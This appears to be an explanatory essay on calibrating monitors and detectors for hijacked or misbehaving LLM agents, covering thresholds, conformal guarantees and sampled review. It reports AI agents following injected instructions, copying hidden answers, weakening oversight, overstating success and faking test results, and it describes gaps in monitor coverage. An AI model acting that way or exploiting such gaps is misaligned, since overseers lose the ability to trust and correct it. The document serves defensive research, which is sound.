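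*What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki, 2026) studies agents that obey malicious instructions hidden in an email, a web page or other material they read. It uses synthetic runs written by a Llama model (AgentDrift) and recorded runs of five models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google (AgentDojo).

Detectors trained on AgentDrift did about as well as chance on AgentDojo, with AUROCs of 0.47 to 0.52. One of them, a simple classifier based on word frequencies, had scored 0.999 on AgentDrift itself. It had learned quirks of the synthetic text. For example, "2026" appeared in 74% of the ordinary harmless runs in the training data and only 5% of the hijacked ones, so the classifier used the year as evidence that a run was harmless.

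Another detector made both kinds of error, as in the worked example. Abbasi and colleagues trained it on four of AgentDrift's five subject areas and tested it on the fifth, using a threshold set on the training data. When the held-out area was medicine, coding or web browsing, its false positive rate rose from 0.1% to between 5% and 11%. The share of hijacked runs it caught fell from 80% to 34.5% in banking and 62% in email. The same language model generated all of these runs, so a change of tasks and tools was enough to make the threshold unreliable.

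They also tested AlignmentCheck, a prompt published by Meta for using a language model to check whether each of an agent's actions serves the user's request. They ran it on two models that they had not trained on these collections.

| Monitor | Collection | Hijacked runs missed | Harmless runs flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | AgentDojo | 10.0% | 17.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | AgentDojo | 11.7% | 3.8% |
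| Llama 3.3 70B | AgentDrift | 15.3% | 22.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | AgentDrift | 12.6% | 31.3% |

Claude's false positive rate was eight times as high on AgentDrift as on AgentDojo. If 2% of runs were hijacked, about one in three of Claude's alarms would be right on AgentDojo and about one in 19 on AgentDrift.

Much of that difference may come from difficult test cases in AgentDrift rather than from the agents. Its 825 harmless test runs include 225 "hard negatives", which are difficult to tell from hijacked runs. If Claude flagged all 225, it flagged only about 33 of the other 600, or 5.5%, which is close to its rate on AgentDojo.

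The difference between the two monitors is harder to explain that way, because both read the same runs. Compared with Claude, Llama flagged more runs of both kinds on AgentDojo but fewer of both kinds on AgentDrift, where a Llama model had written the runs. This pattern would fit monitors giving lower scores to familiar work. But the comparison covers only two monitors, and the collections also differ in tasks, tools and labels, so it is only weak evidence that monitors are lenient towards their own model family.

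A monitor may also react to an agent's circumstances rather than its actions. In *Exposure Is Not Commitment* (2026), a probe trained to detect unsafe actions fired on all 99 runs in which the agent was attacked but still acted safely, and on 18 of 40 runs with no attack. It had mainly learned to detect attacks. Such a probe would raise alarms as often for an agent that resists every attack as for one that always gives in, and all the alarms for the resistant agent would be false.

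Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026), in *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, found a similar problem with refusals. They took runs in which an agent carried out a harmful request and rewrote them so that it refused before doing anything harmful. With most of the models tested, monitors instructed to judge the agent's actions still flagged 28 to 48% of these refusals, against a limit of 10% for harmless runs. Monitors could therefore have a high false positive rate on an agent that often refuses harmful requests. They tested 17 monitor set-ups, but the study can't compare agents because one model, Gemma 4, wrote all the agents' responses.

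Records of real work don't settle the matter, because agents do different jobs. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, a post on the LessWrong forum, used an AI judge to examine 8,600 real coding sessions. In the public part of the data, the judge found severe cases of agents weakening review or monitoring without permission in 1.9% of sessions, and of agents overstating their success in 1.8%. The post warns against comparing these rates between models, because each model worked on a different, non-random set of sessions.

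AI developers monitor their own internal agents and could run the missing comparison. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) reports that developers do not currently disclose even what share of internal agent activity they monitor. Error rates for each monitor-agent pair do not seem to be public either.

### Should a monitor flag unusual behaviour anyway?

Someone could accept all this and still want the unfamiliar agent flagged more often. Nobody knows a new agent's faults, and strange behaviour may be the first sign of one, as it was when reviewers caught an agent copying hidden answers on Commit0. The cost-benefit rule from the first section also supports investigating a new agent on weaker evidence if it is more likely to misbehave or could do more damage.

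This is a good reason to examine new agents closely, but a poor reason to keep the old threshold. In the worked example, the unfamiliar agent triggered 816 more false alarms than the original and only 11 more correct ones. Many of the false alarms would probably come from the same harmless habit, so a reviewer would learn little after the first few dozen. The familiar agent also gets less scrutiny under the old threshold, though it may be just as new and dangerous.

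How suspicious unusual behaviour is also depends on what it is compared with. *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* (2026), a survey, distinguishes methods that look for odd signals in an agent's record from methods that compare the agent's conduct with its task or with safety requirements. An agent that reads 40 files where others read five would stand out to the first kind of method. The second kind would pick out an agent that emails a customer list while fixing a spelling mistake, even if every agent does it. Conflict with the task or with safety requirements is a much better reason for suspicion than an odd signal in the record.

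An operator who wants extra scrutiny for new agents can set the amount directly, for example by reviewing 5% of each new agent's runs in its first month. The amount would then reflect the operator's judgement of the risk rather than how the monitor happened to be calibrated.

### Where the human cases do not carry over

The argument about thresholds is statistical and applies to both people and AI agents. Three other parts of the comparison don't carry over as easily.

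Fairness may require equal flag rates for groups of people, but hardly anyone would say it requires them for GPT and Claude agents. This makes it easier to set separate thresholds for different agents, which can be unlawful for groups of people. The case for accurate thresholds doesn't depend on whether an AI system can be wronged, which is disputed. But the people who use the agents do have a claim to fair treatment. If a monitor keeps interrupting an agent because it works in Arabic, its Arabic-speaking users get worse service.

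Copies of an agent can share a flaw, so they can all fail together. If each of 1,000 employees has an independent 0.1% chance of stealing data, there will be one thief on average and almost never more than five. If 1,000 copies of one agent have a 0.1% chance of sharing a flaw that makes them leak data, the average is also one, but there is a 99.9% chance that none of them has the flaw and a 0.1% chance that all of them do. A monitor that overlooks the flaw in one copy will probably overlook it in the rest. But a reviewer who finds the flaw in one copy learns something about all of them, and can often dismiss a harmless habit for every copy at once.

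An operator can often rerun an agent's task without a suspicious input, which an investigator can't do with an employee. For example, if an agent sends money to a stranger after reading an email, the operator can restore the files, remove the email and run the task again several times. If the payments stop, the email probably caused them. At least one published defence, MELON, already works by rerunning the agent instead of scoring a record of its behaviour. Reruns are less informative when the agent's behaviour varies by chance or when the outside world has changed since the first run.

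### A threshold for each agent

The obvious remedy is to calibrate the monitor separately on each agent. In the worked example, thresholds of 3.33 and 1.33 would give the new agents the original error rates.

Calibration needs examples that someone has checked. Abbasi and colleagues tried doing without them by choosing the threshold that would flag the usual share of 200 unlabelled runs from a new subject area. One detector's average false positive rate had been above 50% in every new area, and this method cut it to between 22% and 31%. Another detector, tested with hijacks in 2% of runs, caught only 12 to 27% of the hijacked runs with this method. A fixed flag rate limits reviewers' workload but doesn't make the flags more accurate.

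No threshold can separate harmless runs from harmful ones when both get the same scores. *Positive-Unlabeled Learning for Agent Safety False Alarm Auditing* (Yan, Gao and colleagues, 2026) examined 510 alarms in four combinations of monitor and dataset. Between 39% and 58% of the alarms were false, and true and false alarms were mixed throughout the ranking, so raising the threshold would have discarded both.

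A weaker monitor therefore has to block more harmless actions to meet a strict limit on misses. *What Can Be Enforced?* (2026) calibrated AI judges to miss at most 10% of harmful actions on average. A judge that was little better than chance could meet this limit only by blocking everything. On a scale where 1 means blocking every harmless action, two larger judges scored 0.58 and 0.03.

### Thresholds with a guarantee

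Group-conditional conformal prediction is a way of setting separate thresholds that comes with a mathematical guarantee. It is also called Mondrian conformal prediction. As the textbook *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) explains, it compares each new case only with past cases from the same group. If the groups are agents, a monitor could use it as follows:

1. Collect n runs by one agent that reviewers have confirmed as harmless, and sort their scores from lowest to highest.
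2. Choose the highest acceptable false positive rate, α, and calculate k = (1 − α)(n + 1), rounded up.
3. Flag a new run by that agent if its score is above the k-th score in the list. If k is larger than n, flag nothing.

The guarantee comes from a simple argument about ranks, which *Socio-Conformal Calibration in Complex Survey Data* (2026) sets out for each group separately. If the new run is harmless and arose under the same conditions as the n earlier ones, its score is equally likely to take any of the n + 1 places in the combined ranking. The monitor flags it only if it lands in one of the top n + 1 − k places, so

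P(flag given harmless) = (n + 1 − k)/(n + 1) ≤ α.

This ignores ties, which can only reduce the number of flags. It holds even if the scores are not normally distributed and the monitor performs poorly.

With 99 harmless runs and a target of 1%, k is 99, so the monitor flags a new run only if it outscores all 99. With 98 runs, k is still 99, which is more than the number of runs, so the monitor can't flag anything. A target of 0.1% would require at least 999 confirmed harmless runs for each agent.

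The guarantee has several limits:

- **It is an average over possible calibration sets.** With 99 runs and a 1% target, there is about a 5% chance that the threshold's real false positive rate is above 3%.
- **It covers groups, not individual runs.** *Conformal Prediction Sets Can Cause Disparate Impact* (2024) notes that a guarantee for every individual case is impossible without assumptions about the data. A monitor could keep its promise for an agent overall while flagging half of its harmless work in Hindi.
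- **The groups can't overlap.** To get guarantees for six agents on each of five kinds of task, an operator would need 30 groups and 2,970 harmless runs. *Conformal Prediction With Conditional Guarantees* (2023) develops a method that allows overlapping groups.
- **It doesn't limit misses.** *Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control* (2026) extends the approach to other kinds of error and to groups defined partly by the true label, such as "misbehaving runs by agent A". The operator would then need confirmed examples of that agent misbehaving, which are scarce for a new agent.
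- **It assumes stable conditions.** An update to the agent, or a new set of tools, can invalidate the calibration.

### An agent's own history

A monitor can also compare an agent with its own past behaviour. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) proposes a behavioural "fingerprint" measured over a period such as 30 days. In its example, a trading agent refuses 3% of requests, makes trades averaging $5,000 and responds in 220 milliseconds. A sudden jump in trade size could mean that someone has hijacked or altered the agent. Slower responses could have the same cause, or the server could just be overloaded.

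As with employees, comparing an agent with its own history avoids penalising it for always working differently from others but can't detect misbehaviour that never changes. Suppose one agent has faked 5% of its test results since its first day, and another used to fake none but now fakes 1%. Only the second departs from its history, although the first fakes results five times as often. Persistent misbehaviour can also become part of a baseline that keeps updating, a problem that *From Noise to Signal* (2026) calls "baseline normalisation".

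Comparing the agent with other agents can reveal a fault that is always present in its behaviour, but not a fault that all the agents share. A written standard can reveal both kinds if the monitor applies it correctly. The three comparisons fail in different ways, so it makes sense to use them together.

### Mixed panels

A panel of monitors from different developers might cancel out any one monitor's leniency towards its own model family. Suppose three monitors decide by majority vote. Two miss 12% of an agent's misbehaviour, and the third, which is familiar with the agent, misses 43%. If their mistakes are independent, the panel misses about 10%. If all three are familiar with the agent and miss 43% each, the panel misses about 40%, only slightly less than each monitor alone.

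In Sanna's results, a majority vote of the six detectors was right only 62.8% of the time. For any given agent, one detector had been trained on the agent's model and the other five performed close to chance. If those five guessed independently and a coin toss settled ties, the expected accuracy would be about 63%, almost exactly the published figure.

Training one detector on runs from all six models was much more accurate, at 89.8%. Adding the model's identity as an input raised accuracy only slightly, to 90.6%. Most of the benefit came from having examples of every agent, and an operator won't have examples of a new one.

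Agreement among panel members is also weak evidence that they are right because, as Yan and colleagues point out, it can't reveal a bias they all share.

### Reviewing work that nobody flagged

Each of these remedies requires knowing which runs are harmful. Reviewers can't learn that from alarms alone, so they also need to read a random sample of the runs that the monitor passed.

*ScopeBench* (2026), which tests whether agents stay within the limits of an assignment, checked its AI judge against human reviewers. The reviewers labelled 100 of the study's runs, 50 that the judge had flagged and 50 that it had passed, without seeing its verdicts. The researchers then reweighted the results to match the actual proportions of flagged and passed runs. The reviewers agreed with 36 of the 50 flags (72%), and the judge's errors were mainly false alarms.

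The reweighting matters because passed runs usually far outnumber flagged ones. Suppose a monitor flags 200 of 10,000 runs, and reviewers read 100 flagged runs and 100 passed ones. They find misbehaviour in 72 of the flagged runs and one of the passed ones. Scaled up to all 10,000 runs, this gives an estimated 144 cases among the flagged runs and 98 among the passed ones, so the monitor misses about 40% of all misbehaviour. Without reweighting, its miss rate would appear to be about 1.4% (1 in 73).

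The estimate is rough because that one passed run represents 98 others. Its 95% interval is about 2% to 79%, and narrowing it would take many hundreds more reviews. Reviewers can save effort by sampling more heavily from new agents and those with access to sensitive systems, as long as they reweight the results. They also have to recognise misbehaviour, which may be difficult in long technical runs.

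The sample should include work that the monitor never read, because a new threshold cannot fix a gap in coverage. According to *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, the evaluator METR found that Anthropic's internal monitoring covered only activity in the coding tool Claude Code and missed calls to subagents, the helper agents that an agent starts. OpenAI's monitors did not catch internal models that attacked the AI company Hugging Face, because the monitors were not running on the tests involved.
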